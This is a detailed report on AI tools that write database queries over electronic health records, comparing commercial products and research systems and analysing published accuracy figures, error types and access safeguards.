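A user has to click the link to see any results, so a click shows interest in the answer before the user has checked it. Users had clicked the link in 9 of the 18 chats they rated negatively. In 5 of the 29 chats with positive ratings, nobody had opened the results, so those five ratings can't be based on the list of patients.

Usefulness is also different from correctness, since a plausible list would look useful to most people even if a fifth of the patients were missing. Negative ratings aren't a reliable count of wrong queries either. Of the 12 that the paper describes individually, 6 concerned requests that the tool wasn't built for, such as adding a new user or speaking to a human. Besides the PERT case, one clear query error came in response to a request for the rate of personality disorder among people aged 15 and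 over. The tool failed to find the concept for that age group, proceeded as if none existed and gave an approximate answer.

Because 307 chats were unrated, the 82 requests that the researchers scored against reference lists are much better evidence of accuracy. The results for those requests are less favourable.

### Is a readable query easy to check?

Boyle and colleagues built the tool on the view that queries are "easy to verify but labour intensive to produce". A clinician who can't read SQL can read "Diabetes II AND Semaglutide last 3mos" and decide whether it matches the request. The claim is plausible, but they didn't test whether users notice wrong expressions. Some later experiments on human checking do test this.

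The choice between "Semaglutide last 3mos" and "Semaglutide last 12mos" is a good test of the claim. Suppose someone asks on 1 December who takes semaglutide. A patient who stopped in June is on the 12-month list but not on the 3-month list. A patient who collected a four-month supply in mid-August still takes the drug but is missing from the 3-month list. The right choice depends on the user's purpose, which is information the model may not have. The shorter period suits a check on current spending, and the longer one suits a search for anyone who might have had a side effect this year.

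A user who sees a concept's full name can catch a wrong choice of time period. But the expression in the paper's opening example is just "Diabetes Type II AND Semaglutide", which doesn't show that the semaglutide concept in the appendix has a three-month limit.

The codes behind a name are harder still to check. The concept for type 2 diabetes contains more than 160 codes, including one for a history of the disease. Such codes determine whether the list includes a patient whose diabetes has resolved, but the expression doesn't show them. Semaglutide is the ingredient of Ozempic, Rybelsus tablets and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, so a request for patients on Ozempic can return people who have never taken it. Reusing local definitions requires users to trust the people who wrote them, but it is still safer than letting a model invent a new list of codes each time, because analysts can correct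 a faulty concept once for everyone.

The expressions are also easy to read partly because they leave out most questions about time. eHealthScope can handle a time condition only if someone has already built it into a concept. The 39 cohort questions came from Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2025), *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records*, whose system had to find both the right patients and the date each one entered the cohort. Boyle and colleagues removed the time conditions before using the questions, so the scores don't measure how well the tool handles them. Staff do ask such questions, though, including one family doctor who wanted the new diagnoses of high blood pressure in the last 12 months.

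Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's system also shows how many patients remain after each criterion, so a reader can check the counts as well as the wording. If one criterion cuts a list from 4,000 patients to 12, it deserves a closer look.

The metformin question from earlier also depends on time, because it asks for each patient's latest eGFR. ClinQueryAgent could answer it only if an analyst had already defined a concept for a latest eGFR below 30. If the nearest concept covered any eGFR below 30, the tool might write "Metformin AND eGFR below 30". A clinician could easily read that as correct, but the list would include patient 1, whose kidneys have recovered.

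## Products and research tools that connect models to patient records

ClinQueryAgent serves one area of England, but several companies now offer hospitals and researchers tools for querying patient records in plain language. Some of these products write queries to answer population-level questions, while others only retrieve data from one patient's chart.

### Products that write queries

Epic, whose record system many large US hospitals use, released its SideKick assistant in November 2024. SideKick works inside SlicerDicer, which lets staff produce reports without a report writer, according to Epic's *Healthcare Intelligence*. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR*, Epic's Jackie Gerhart explains that SlicerDicer users had to choose the population, the measure and how to divide the results. SideKick now takes these steps in conversation with the user.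 Epic's *AI for Operations* describes this as building queries, although Gerhart's account suggests that SideKick fills in SlicerDicer's settings rather than writing SQL freely.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) suggests that clinicians at the New Jersey hospital group type "Show me pediatric patients with high lead levels." To run this search, SideKick would need an age limit, a lead threshold and a rule for whether old results count. If it counted any high result, the list would include children whose levels had since fallen, just as the short metformin query included patient 1. Such lists can matter for public health. Epic recounts how the pediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha used her hospital's Epic data to investigate suspected lead in the water in Flint, Michigan, after health departments refused to share theirs.

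Epic's pages on SideKick give no accuracy figures. Universities recommend SlicerDicer itself mainly for early estimates. Duke CTSI's *Use Cases for Data Tools* (2021), which predates SideKick, recommends SlicerDicer for "rough counts" of patients who meet simple criteria. Columbia University's *SlicerDicer for Research* suggests using it to estimate the size of a possible study population before formally requesting data.

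In May 2026, Flatiron Health, which collects cancer patients' records for research, introduced Telescope, a tool that writes SQL and runs it on the company's database of nearly 6 million patients. *Flatiron's AI-Driven Telescope Makes Data Access More User-Friendly* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Flatiron's Conal Scanlon asked for patients with triple-negative breast cancer. This cancer lacks three receptors, including HER2, so Telescope may first prompt the user to define HER2 status. For genetic sequencing, it can ask the user whether to use the most recent test or any negative result.

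Telescope then displays a plain-language summary of the query alongside the SQL. Scanlon said that ordinary language models wrote accurate queries only 50% to 60% of the time, and that custom reasoning and questions like these raised the figure to over 90%. Caffrey's article doesn't say how many questions Flatiron tested or who judged the answers. Telescope is intended mainly for drug companies and academic researchers, so a wrong answer is more likely to distort a study than to change one patient's treatment directly.

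### ChatGPT and the individual chart

In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and other health organizations, to Epic. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests questions such as what has changed since a patient's last visit. The connection retrieves chart data through FHIR, and the examples in OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* each concern one named patient. Neither page describes a way to write queries across all of a hospital's patients. Epic has planned a similar chart search for Art, its assistant for clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*.

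Retrieval avoids faulty joins but can still be incomplete. The hospital's settings, the data types it has approved and the user's permissions determine which data ChatGPT can reach. If a hospital had not approved laboratory results, ChatGPT might report to a doctor that it found no recent eGFR for a patient whose chart contains one.

Physicians asked by OpenAI to rate responses across 27 clinical uses judged 99.1% safe in 4,363 ratings, which leaves roughly 40 ratings that were not "safe". ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that medication history and safety review had the lowest score, 97.9% over 284 tasks. Safety is an easier standard than accuracy, since an answer can leave out a test result without putting the patient at risk. OpenAI also published accuracy ratings, with over 93% of responses "good" or better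 for each source, but these covered public sources such as drug labels, not patients' charts.

### Outside agents in Epic from 2027

*Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes a feature that lets Epic's AI agents find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. In November, Epic's Antonia Papajani said the company would also let outside agents connect to Epic. Both kinds of connection are planned for 2027 and will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach outside data and tools.

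It is unclear whether outside agents will be able to write population-level queries. Papajani gave neither a release month nor a list of functions (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Brendan Keeler, a specialist in health data exchange, said at the same event that MCP would have the same limits as the functions a record system makes available.

Some analysts are working on their own tools. The *Epic Special Interest Group* page of HDAA, an association of health data analysts, lists a session on an agent that turns plain language into SQL for Clarity and Caboodle, Epic's reporting databases. The group also scheduled a session on introducing SideKick effectively.

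### CELEC, where the model sees only table and column names

Researchers report their tools' errors in much more detail. *Reliable Curation of EHR Dataset via Large Language Models under Environmental Constraints* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CELEC, a tool built at Duke University to use a cloud model without sending it patient records. The model receives the user's question, the names and types of the tables and columns, and two solved questions with a similar meaning. It then writes SQL, which the hospital runs on its own computer. Unlike ClinQueryAgent, which also keeps patient data away from its model, CELEC lets the model write the whole query.

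This separation has possible gaps. A user can type a patient's name into the question. CELEC also sends database error messages back to the model so it can try again, and these messages sometimes quote the value that caused the error.

CELEC, using OpenAI's 2025 model o3, correctly answered 81.05% of 707 questions about MIMIC-IV. Each question took about six seconds and cost about 1.5 cents. Accuracy fell to 50.21% without solved examples in the prompt. Most of the stored examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so a hospital with no such collection might get considerably worse results with the same model.

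About 35% of the failures were syntax errors, which a database reports. The other failures amount to roughly 12% of all questions, and many involved ties in rankings. If two tests share fourth place, the reference answer to "the top four tests" can include both, while CELEC's queries often stopped at four rows. Either reading is defensible, but a user who sees only four tests will not know that the query left out a fifth.

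### M3 on questions the database can answer

*M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets a chat model query MIMIC-IV through MCP. The model can call functions to list the tables, inspect a table or run a query, and ready-made functions for common requests such as laboratory results. Unlike CELEC's model, it also reads the results. If the model runs in a company's cloud, the results leave the institution. The researchers therefore tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20B, on a laptop as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the cloud.

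Claude and gpt-oss-20B answered the same 100 questions about a 100-patient demonstration version of MIMIC-IV. At least two people checked each answer, including one with technical expertise and one with clinical expertise. Claude got 94 right and gpt-oss-20B got 93, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

Several of the errors would be hard to spot from the answer alone. One question was about patients who had a "serology/blood" test, which is the exact name of a specimen type in the database. Eight patients had one, but the models also counted other blood tests and answered 41 and 40. Another question was how many current patients were aged 60 or above. Claude counted everyone without a recorded death and answered 44, while the reference query counted those still in hospital and returned 1. For a question about patients with a body mass index of 35.0 to 35.9,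 gpt-oss-20B didn't find the specific code and used one for general obesity.

At least one model failed on each of ten questions, and Al Attrach and colleagues attribute the failures on five of them to ambiguous wording. The ambiguity partly excuses the models, but clinicians also ask ambiguous questions, and a reader who sees only the number 44 cannot tell which meaning of "current" Claude chose.

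M3's higher score does not show that M3 is better than CELEC, because the two teams used different models and different selections of questions. M3's reviewers could also accept an answer worded differently if it meant the same thing, while CELEC's test compared result tables.

### M3 on questions the database can't answer

If the database does not contain the answer to a question, the model should abstain, which means giving no answer. Xiong and colleagues removed such questions from their test. Al Attrach and colleagues gave 100 unanswerable questions to gpt-oss-20B, which abstained on 69. They did not test Claude on these questions.

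In 15 cases the model answered from general medical knowledge, for example by describing the side effects of the anaesthetic propofol. A user might notice that such an answer doesn't come from the records. In 12 other cases the model ran a valid query but gave the result a misleading label. When asked for the invoice numbers of living female patients, it returned event identifiers from the cost table and labelled them as invoice numbers. The remaining four responses included requests for clarification and misreadings of the question.

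The full benchmark that supplied the questions has 934 answerable and 233 unanswerable ones. Based on its results, gpt-oss-20B would give wrong responses to about 12% of that mix, compared with 7% of answerable questions alone. Both of M3's models are now old, and newer ones may abstain more reliably, but accuracy on answerable questions alone doesn't measure this.

### The tools side by side

The table compares the five tools that people have used or tested. What a tool shows its user can matter legally as well as practically, because one factor under US device law is whether a clinician can review the basis of an answer.

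| Tool | Who may use it | What data it reaches | Can it change records? | What it shows the user to check | Published accuracy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKick | Staff with access to SlicerDicer | The hospital's patients, or the user's own | Epic describes only reporting | The SlicerDicer report it builds | None on Epic's pages |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Clinicians at approved organizations, with their own Epic accounts | Charts the user may already open | No | Pointers to supporting chart entries | 99.1% rated "safe"; no accuracy rate for chart answers |
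| Telescope | Mainly drug companies and academic researchers | Flatiron's cancer database | Flatiron describes only analysis | Plain-language summary and SQL | "Over 90%", by the company's account |
| CELEC | Researchers; a prototype | MIMIC in tests; the model sees only table and column names | Tested only on research copies | Table of results and a chart | 81.05% of 707 answerable questions |
| M3 | Researchers; the full database requires approval | MIMIC-IV | No, by design | SQL and results | 93% to 94% of 100 answerable questions; 69% abstention on 100 unanswerable ones |

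### What access limits prevent

A read-only account lets a model look up data but not change or delete it. OpenAI's connection is read-only, so it can't update a record, place an order or message a patient. M3 checks each query before it runs and blocks any that would alter data. On its own, a check like this is weaker than a read-only database account, because a query it misses could still alter data if the account allows changes.

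Per-user permissions stop people from using a model to see records they couldn't otherwise open. Each clinician signs in to OpenAI's connection with their own Epic account, and ChatGPT can't override that account's restrictions. Users still need to be careful, and Sawant and Deonarine (2026), in *Introduction to the Data2Evidence Cohort Query Tool*, warn SlicerDicer users at Mount Sinai against accidentally opening patient data without authorization. Two clinicians may also get different counts from the same question if one has permission to see fewer patients.

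Running queries on a separate copy of the database protects the live system that staff use to treat patients. A badly written join can match every row of one large table with every row of another, which could slow the live system for everyone. But the copy may be out of date. If it updates overnight, it won't contain this morning's eGFR results.

A time limit stops such a query before it ties up the computer for hours. M3 has related limits on the size of results and on how often each user can send queries. A size cap can cause a silent error. If a tool returns only the first 1,000 patients on a longer list, the model may report 1,000 as the total.

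Logs record who asked for what and when. They discourage misuse and help a hospital investigate it, but they can't stop a harmful query. They could also help staff trace everyone who received an answer from a query that later proved faulty. M3 and ChatGPT for Healthcare offer logs, although Al Attrach and colleagues have not yet formally tested M3's security features. Malicious text in a patient's record or in an agent's memory can mislead a model.

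None of these limits detects a wrong answer. The short metformin query returns the wrong list of patients, even though it only reads data, needs no special permissions and finishes almost at once. Running it on a separate copy of the database and keeping a complete log entry would not correct the list.

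## Three studies in which experts checked the generated queries

To find a wrong answer, someone usually has to read the query and compare it with the question. Three research teams had experts do this for SQL written by language models.

*Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses* (Far, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that the team built at the University of California, San Francisco, for a dataset of 2,420 patients with liver cancer. Two team members who often worked with the data wrote 30 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the SQL. The team compared the results with a data scientist's own queries.

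For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations into Executable EHR Phenotyping Algorithms* (2026), Yan, Xin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turn published definitions of five conditions into OMOP queries, and two experts rated the results. The conditions were acute kidney injury, autoimmune disease, inherited high cholesterol, major cardiovascular events and type 2 diabetes. The Vanderbilt University group had tried GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Bard on three conditions in 2023 and reported that work in *Large language models facilitate the generation of electronic health record phenotyping algorithms* (2024).

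*Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of GPT-4 at Asan Medical Center in Seoul to turn clinical trials' entry criteria into OMOP queries for finding patients who might qualify. Two experts rated the queries for seven trials. A separate experiment compared eight models, but software checked the results.

### How often the queries were right

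One version of the UCSF chatbot gave GPT-4o a description of every column. It interpreted 22 of the 30 questions correctly (73.3%) and wrote correct SQL for 19 (63.3%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for correct SQL is wide, from 44.9% to 79.7%. The other version searched for columns that resembled the question and wrote correct SQL for 16 questions, but the difference is too small to show that this version was worse.

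All the UCSF data was in one table, so GPT-4o never had to write a join and couldn't make the mistake that listed patient 2 twice in the short metformin query. More than a third of its queries were still wrong. The people asking the questions also knew the dataset well, and a clinician who didn't would probably ask vaguer ones. M3 scored much higher on data spread across several tables (94% with Claude Sonnet 4), but with a newer model and on benchmark questions, some of which used the database's exact labels.

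At Vanderbilt, the models received each definition in three forms, which made 30 queries in all. Each expert rated every query from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, including its logic, its time rules and how much editing it needed. For editing, Yan and colleagues defined 0 as more than three hours of work or a complete restructuring, and 4 as ten minutes or less. The mean ratings, which the paper presents as charts, followed a similar pattern for both models.

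| Input | What the model received | Experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | Text, tables, diagrams and any pseudocode (rules written out like a program) | High for overall logic and time rules |
| Text only | Text and tables | Close to those for the full document |
| Diagrams only | Flowcharts and other diagrams | Much lower, especially for logic, thresholds, time rules and readiness for use |

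A hospital whose definition exists only as a flowchart should therefore write it out in words before giving it to a model like these. Yan and colleagues also recommend pseudocode, because autoimmune disease had the clearest pseudocode and the highest ratings. But ratings hardly fell in the text-only version, which left out the pseudocode, so the clear writing in the rest of the autoimmune disease document may partly explain its high ratings.

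All 30 Vanderbilt queries ran after minor fixes. On a scale from 1 to 4, the Asan experts gave GPT-4's queries an average of 3.99 for correct SQL and 3.89 for correct use of OMOP's tables, but only 3.19 for matching the meaning of the criteria. GPT-4 rated its own queries 3.53 on that last measure, so relying on its ratings would have understated the problem.

The errors the three teams describe fall into five types: a wrong column, a wrong or incomplete concept set, wrong logic or a wrong threshold, a wrong time window, and a misread question.

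### The wrong column

MELD is a score for the severity of liver disease. Doctors calculate it mainly from blood tests and use it to decide who needs a transplant soonest. One UCSF question asked for the median MELD score of patients over 70 listed for transplant. The better version of the chatbot used the column `meld_pre_last`, which holds the score from before the transplant evaluation. The other version used `MELD_at_Transplant`. Far and colleagues judged the earlier score correct, because the question was about people on the waiting list.

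The two columns can differ because liver disease may worsen while a patient waits. They also probably cover different patients. A patient who died waiting or left the list presumably has no score at transplant, and SQL's median function skips blanks. The second query would then return a median for transplant recipients only, with no sign that the others were missing.

Both queries selected patients by age alone. The dataset covers people evaluated for a transplant, and evaluation doesn't always lead to a place on the list. So even the query that used the right column is correct only if everyone in the table was listed.

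The better version failed 11 questions, in which the team recorded 17 errors. The most common error was using the wrong column, which happened 5 times.

### The wrong or incomplete concept set

Lee, Jang and colleagues ran the queries for four criteria on the Asan database, which holds records of almost five million patients. They compared each resulting list of patients with the list produced by a validated concept set from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a US research project. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

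| Criterion | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.81 |
| Uncontrolled high blood pressure | 0.18 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.03 |
| Pregnancy | 0.00 |

Every patient the query returned for type 2 diabetes was also on the reference list, so precision was 100%. But the query found only about 3% of the patients on that list, which is its recall. The researchers think it left out the more specific codes beneath the general one, much as a search for exactly "250" misses "250.02". In a database this large, 3% of the patients with diabetes could still be thousands of people, so the result might look reasonable.

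Overall, GPT-4 chose the right code for only 48.5% of 357 clinical terms, compared with 32.0% for OHDSI's own matching tool, which relies mainly on spelling. GPT-4 did best on drugs (72.7%) and worst on measurements such as laboratory tests (38.3%).

Claude Opus 4.1 made similar errors at Vanderbilt. Even when given the full document on autoimmune disease, it added conditions that were not in the definition and omitted many that were.

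### Invented codes and "usable" SQL

A model can also write a code that doesn't exist. The eight-model experiment at Asan tested for this with 19 trials and five prompts, for 95 attempts per model and 760 in total. Software flagged queries that contained an invalid code or a related fault, and the researchers called all of these hallucinations. Usable SQL, which the paper calls "effective SQL", is the share of attempts that produced SQL multiplied by the share without hallucinations. The last column below applies that formula to the published rates.

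| Model | Produced SQL | Flagged | Queries with nonexistent codes | Usable, as published | Usable, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4% | 21.1% | 5 | 75.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.8% | 26.3% | 0 | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97.9% | 33.7% | 0 | 45.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100.0% | 36.8% | 2 | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 89.5% | 33.7% | 3 | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.5% | 45.3% | 5 | 69.5% | 49.5% |
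| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.4% | 49.5% | 5 | 65.3% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3 | 16.8% | 1.1% | 0 | 13.7% | 16.6% |

Nonexistent codes accounted for only 20 of the 235 faults that the researchers classified. The most common fault, with 80 cases, was a real code of the wrong kind, such as a drug code where the query needed a diagnosis code. The count of 20 may be too high. The software checked codes against a synthetic dataset with about 27,000 of OMOP's more than two million concepts, so it could have flagged real codes missing from that dataset as nonexistent.

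Lee, Jang and colleagues conclude that a small free model, Llama 3 8B, can outperform GPT-4. The published figures do not match the paper's own formula, and when the formula is applied, Llama's lead shrinks from about 30 points to 5. The researchers attribute GPT-4's low score to placeholders, which are gaps left for a person to fill in, but one of the five prompts encouraged models to leave placeholders when unsure. A placeholder makes a query unusable until someone completes it, but it is safer than a wrong code because anyone reading the query can see it.

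Whichever figures are right, they don't show that Llama's queries were clinically correct. A query counts as usable if the model produces it and the software finds no errors in it. GPT-4's type 2 diabetes query could count as usable even though it misses 97% of the patients, because it has a real diabetes code in the right place. The comparison of patient lists used only the GPT-4 system, so it doesn't show which patients Llama's queries would have found.

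### Wrong logic or a wrong threshold

The Vanderbilt definition of autoimmune disease requires repeated diagnoses over time. OpenAI's o3 had the full document but wrote a query that accepted a single diagnosis or laboratory result. In simplified form, the difference for diagnoses is this:

```sql
-- One diagnosis is enough
SELECT DISTINCT person_id
FROM autoimmune_diagnoses;

-- Diagnoses on at least two dates
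SELECT person_id
FROM autoimmune_diagnoses
GROUP BY person_id
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT diagnosis_date) >= 2;
```

Definitions often require a code to appear more than once because a single code is weak evidence of a disease. For example, a doctor may record lupus as the reason for a blood test that then rules it out. The first query includes that patient in the cohort, but the second does so only if the code appears again on another date.

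Autoimmune disease still received the highest overall ratings of the five conditions, so a good average rating does not rule out an error that changes which patients are included in the cohort.

Some errors of this type matter less. Claude Opus 4.1's query for staging acute kidney injury accepted a rise in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, to at least three times its baseline. The definition required more than three times. The difference affects only patients at exactly three times their baseline, such as someone whose result rose from 0.8 to 2.4.

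### The wrong time window

For major cardiovascular events, Claude Opus 4.1 used the absolute number of days between two dates instead of a window before or after a particular event, so the order of the dates didn't matter. If researchers were looking for patients who were already taking a statin when they had a heart attack, a query like this could include people who started the drug a month later because of the heart attack.

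Al Attrach and colleagues found a related mistake when they tested M3. They asked for the change between a patient's last two blood pressure readings, but Claude Sonnet 4 compared the wrong pair and reported a rise of 8 mmHg instead of a fall of 9. A clinician could catch that mistake by opening the patient's chart, but could not check an answer about thousands of patients against a single chart.

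### The misread question

Another UCSF question was "What is the most common reason for delisting?" Delisting is removal from the transplant waiting list. GPT-4o counted the patients whose outcome began with "Delisted" but didn't retrieve the reasons, which would have required information from related columns.

It also misread a request for the tumor characteristics of patients over 70. The query counted the matching rows and labelled the total "Number_of_Tumors". The query returned nothing, so the mistake did no harm. If the query had worked, and if each row stands for a patient, the user would have mistaken the number of patients for the number of tumors.

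### Which errors a clinician could see

The table gives one example of each type and considers a clinician who sees the result but not the query.

| Error | Example | Visible in the result alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | MELD score at transplant instead of before evaluation (Far and colleagues) | No, both medians would look plausible |
| Wrong or incomplete concept set | About 3% of patients with type 2 diabetes found (Lee, Jang and colleagues) | Only to someone who knows roughly how many to expect |
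| Wrong logic or threshold | One autoimmune diagnosis accepted instead of repeated ones (Yan and colleagues) | No, every patient has a relevant diagnosis or test result on record |
| Wrong time window | Days before and after an event treated alike (Yan and colleagues) | Not from a count, but possibly from a list that shows both dates |
| Misread question | Delisted patients counted, but no reasons given (Far and colleagues) | Yes, the answer contains no reasons |

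Only the delisting error is obvious. Other misread questions, like the one about "current" patients in the M3 test, can be much harder to spot. Only 2 of the 17 errors in the better UCSF version were failures to return any output, so most of its wrong answers probably looked normal.

Seeing the query would help readers catch some of these errors more than others. A liver specialist who saw the column name `MELD_at_Transplant` would probably question it without knowing any SQL. A missing rule about repeated diagnoses is harder to notice, because the reader has to remember the definition and check the query against it. Missing codes are even harder to notice in a list of numbers.

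### Newer models

The three studies all used models that are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of the studies with current ones. Newer models don't always do better at this task. *Robust Clinical Querying with Local LLMs* (Blašković, Tanković and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 64.6% right and GPT-4o 66.1% in an automated test on MIMIC questions.

Models have also continued to invent codes, at least when they have to recall them from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in discharge summaries. When the models could not look codes up, 11% to 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition. When they had to choose from five codes found by a search, invented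 codes almost disappeared, but precision fell from around 70% to 20% or less. A likely reason is that the right code was often not among the five. The task was coding notes rather than writing SQL. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and that product helped produce the reference labels.

The closest thing to an update is *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026), from the drug company Bayer. *ASCENT* uses roughly 150 questions that each contain a trap. One asks how many adults develop gout within a year, and a query fails if it counts people who already had gout. When Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the SQL within a fixed sequence of steps, the queries avoided the trap about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 agents that could inspect the data and revise their queries avoided it in 62% to 84% of cases, depending on the setup.

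These scores aren't comparable with UCSF's 63.3%. The Bayer questions are deliberately difficult, and the same team reports over 95% accuracy on routine descriptive questions. But language models did the grading, and they passed an answer if it avoided the question's one trap, even if it contained a different error.

Bayer staff also used the tool on real projects between July and September 2026, and the mistakes that mattered produced no error message. Some queries counted billing records instead of hospital stays, and in others, automatic expansion of a code list made a definition broader than intended. Users could sometimes tell that a result was wrong because it was an implausible zero, a near-perfect match or a count that did not fit what they knew of the disease.

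## EHR-Complex, a test of questions that span many tables

Experts can check only a limited number of queries by hand, and UCSF's 30 questions left a wide margin of error. A larger test needs questions with known answers so that software can grade the responses. *EHR-Complex*, released in June 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has 3,915 such test questions and another 48,092 for training models. The questions cover all of MIMIC-IV, which has about 365,000 patients, 31 tables and more than 500 million records. The questions used to test EHRAgent covered fewer than 1,000 patients per database.

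### How the researchers made the questions

The researchers arranged each patient's records as a graph that linked events such as hospital stays, diagnoses and blood tests by relations such as "precedes". They picked out chains of events, for example a stay with a certain diagnosis followed by a later stay with a certain test. A language model turned each chain into an SQL template with gaps for the diagnosis, the test and other details. The researchers kept only queries that ran, returned at least one row and gave a single definite answer, which left 796 templates. They then filled the gaps with different values and worded each question in several ways, producing about 52,000 questions.

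One template is for questions about the average number of days between a stay with a given diagnosis and test and a later stay with another test. In one such question, the first stay has a diagnosis of high cholesterol and a count of basophils, a type of white blood cell, and the later stay has a cholesterol ratio test. The average is 609.53 days.

The reference queries are long. The researchers counted an average of 31.93 structural components per query, such as joins, conditions and nested queries. Queries for the MIMIC-III questions in EHRSQL average 11.30, and the longer metformin query has about 14 by the same count.

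### One question from start to finish

An agent receives the question, a description of the database and a tool that runs SQL or Python. Each run starts afresh, so the agent can't reuse variables from an earlier one. It has up to 50 rounds to explore the database, try queries and read the results. Software marks the final answer correct only if it exactly matches the stored answer.

One question is how many patients had both an eGFR test and a diagnosis of diverticulosis (small pouches in the bowel wall) without bleeding in their first hospital stay, and then any microbiology test in their second. The agent has to look up the codes for the diagnosis and the eGFR test, number each patient's stays by date, check the first stay for both codes, check the second for any microbiology test, and count the patients who match.

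One agent got the numbering wrong. It looked for the first stay that had both the diagnosis and the test, even if this was the patient's fourth stay, and then checked the one after it. This invented patient shows the difference:

| Stay | Diverticulosis and eGFR test? | Microbiology test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |

The patient should not count, because the first stay has neither the diagnosis nor the test. The agent's rule counts the patient because it starts at stay 2 and finds a microbiology test in stay 3.

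The agent answered 771, but the correct answer was 250. If the rest of its query was correct, its 771 patients include all 250 correct ones, because both rules pick the same stays for those 250. The other 521 are wrongly included, so recall is then 100% and precision is 32%. Few clinicians would know that 771 was too high.

### Patient-level and population-level scores

Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5, open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI, scored highest of the 12 models in the main comparison. Both averaged about 62%. This average gives equal weight to 12 groups of questions (six topics at two levels), so 40 population-level questions about costs count as much as 835 about laboratory tests. When every question counts equally, they score about 60% and 59%, respectively.

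To find the hardest questions, the researchers also ran newer commercial models: GPT-5.4 (at two levels of reasoning effort), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best of these four configurations averaged 65%, and all four failed on the same 954 questions (24.4%). The table gives plain averages over the six topics.

| Model | All groups | Patient-level | Population-level |
|---|---|---|---|
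| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

I would treat the table as weak evidence about which company's models are better, since a low score can reflect how a model works with the test's tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged only 31%, but it often answered after hardly looking at the data, using 2.35 rounds per question compared with about 11 for Kimi-K2.5.

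Every model in the table did far worse on population-level questions than on patient-level ones. Kimi-K2.5, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.40. Longer code doesn't explain the gap, because the population-level reference queries have slightly fewer components on average (30.65) than the patient-level ones (33.49).

### Why one wrong rule changes the total

A more likely explanation is that a population-level query applies each rule to patients with every kind of history. The agent's faulty rule for diverticulosis gives the right result for anyone whose first stay had both the diagnosis and the test. A question about one such patient wouldn't expose the fault, but a question about the whole database can, because it also includes everyone whose diagnosis came later.

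If a rule handles 99% of patients correctly, a question about one patient has a 99% chance of a right answer. If a count depends on 250 patients and the errors are independent, the chance that the rule handles all of them correctly is 0.99^250, or about 8%. The chance of a right answer is somewhat higher, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and a ranking can still be correct with a few patients misplaced. But a faulty rule often errs in one direction, as it did with the 521 extra patients.

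In another published failure, the agent added a time limit that wasn't in the question. The question asked for the most common types of insurance among patients with a certain diagnosis in one stay and a certain test in a later one. The agent assumed that "later" meant within 30 days, and found two patients on Medicaid and one with private insurance. The right answer was six on Medicare, six on Medicaid and two with private insurance, so the added limit removed Medicare from the list.

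### Running the same question four times

If such mistakes were random, a hospital could catch most of them by running each question several times and comparing the answers. To measure consistency, the researchers ran nine models four times on each of 783 of the questions. They set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Qwen3.5-397B got 62% of the questions right on a single run and 53% right on all four. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 61% and 50%.

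If each run had an independent 62% chance of success, all four runs would succeed on only about 15% of questions (0.62^4). The actual share is more than three times as high, so success depends heavily on the question.

Wrong answers also tended to recur on the same questions. In a second set of runs at a higher temperature, Qwen3.5-397B got 70% of questions right at least once in four attempts and the other 30% wrong every time. A single run got about 37% of questions wrong, so roughly four-fifths of its wrong answers were on questions that the model never got right. If errors were independent between attempts, the model would have got only about 2% of questions wrong all four times. On population-level questions alone, it got 49% wrong all four times.

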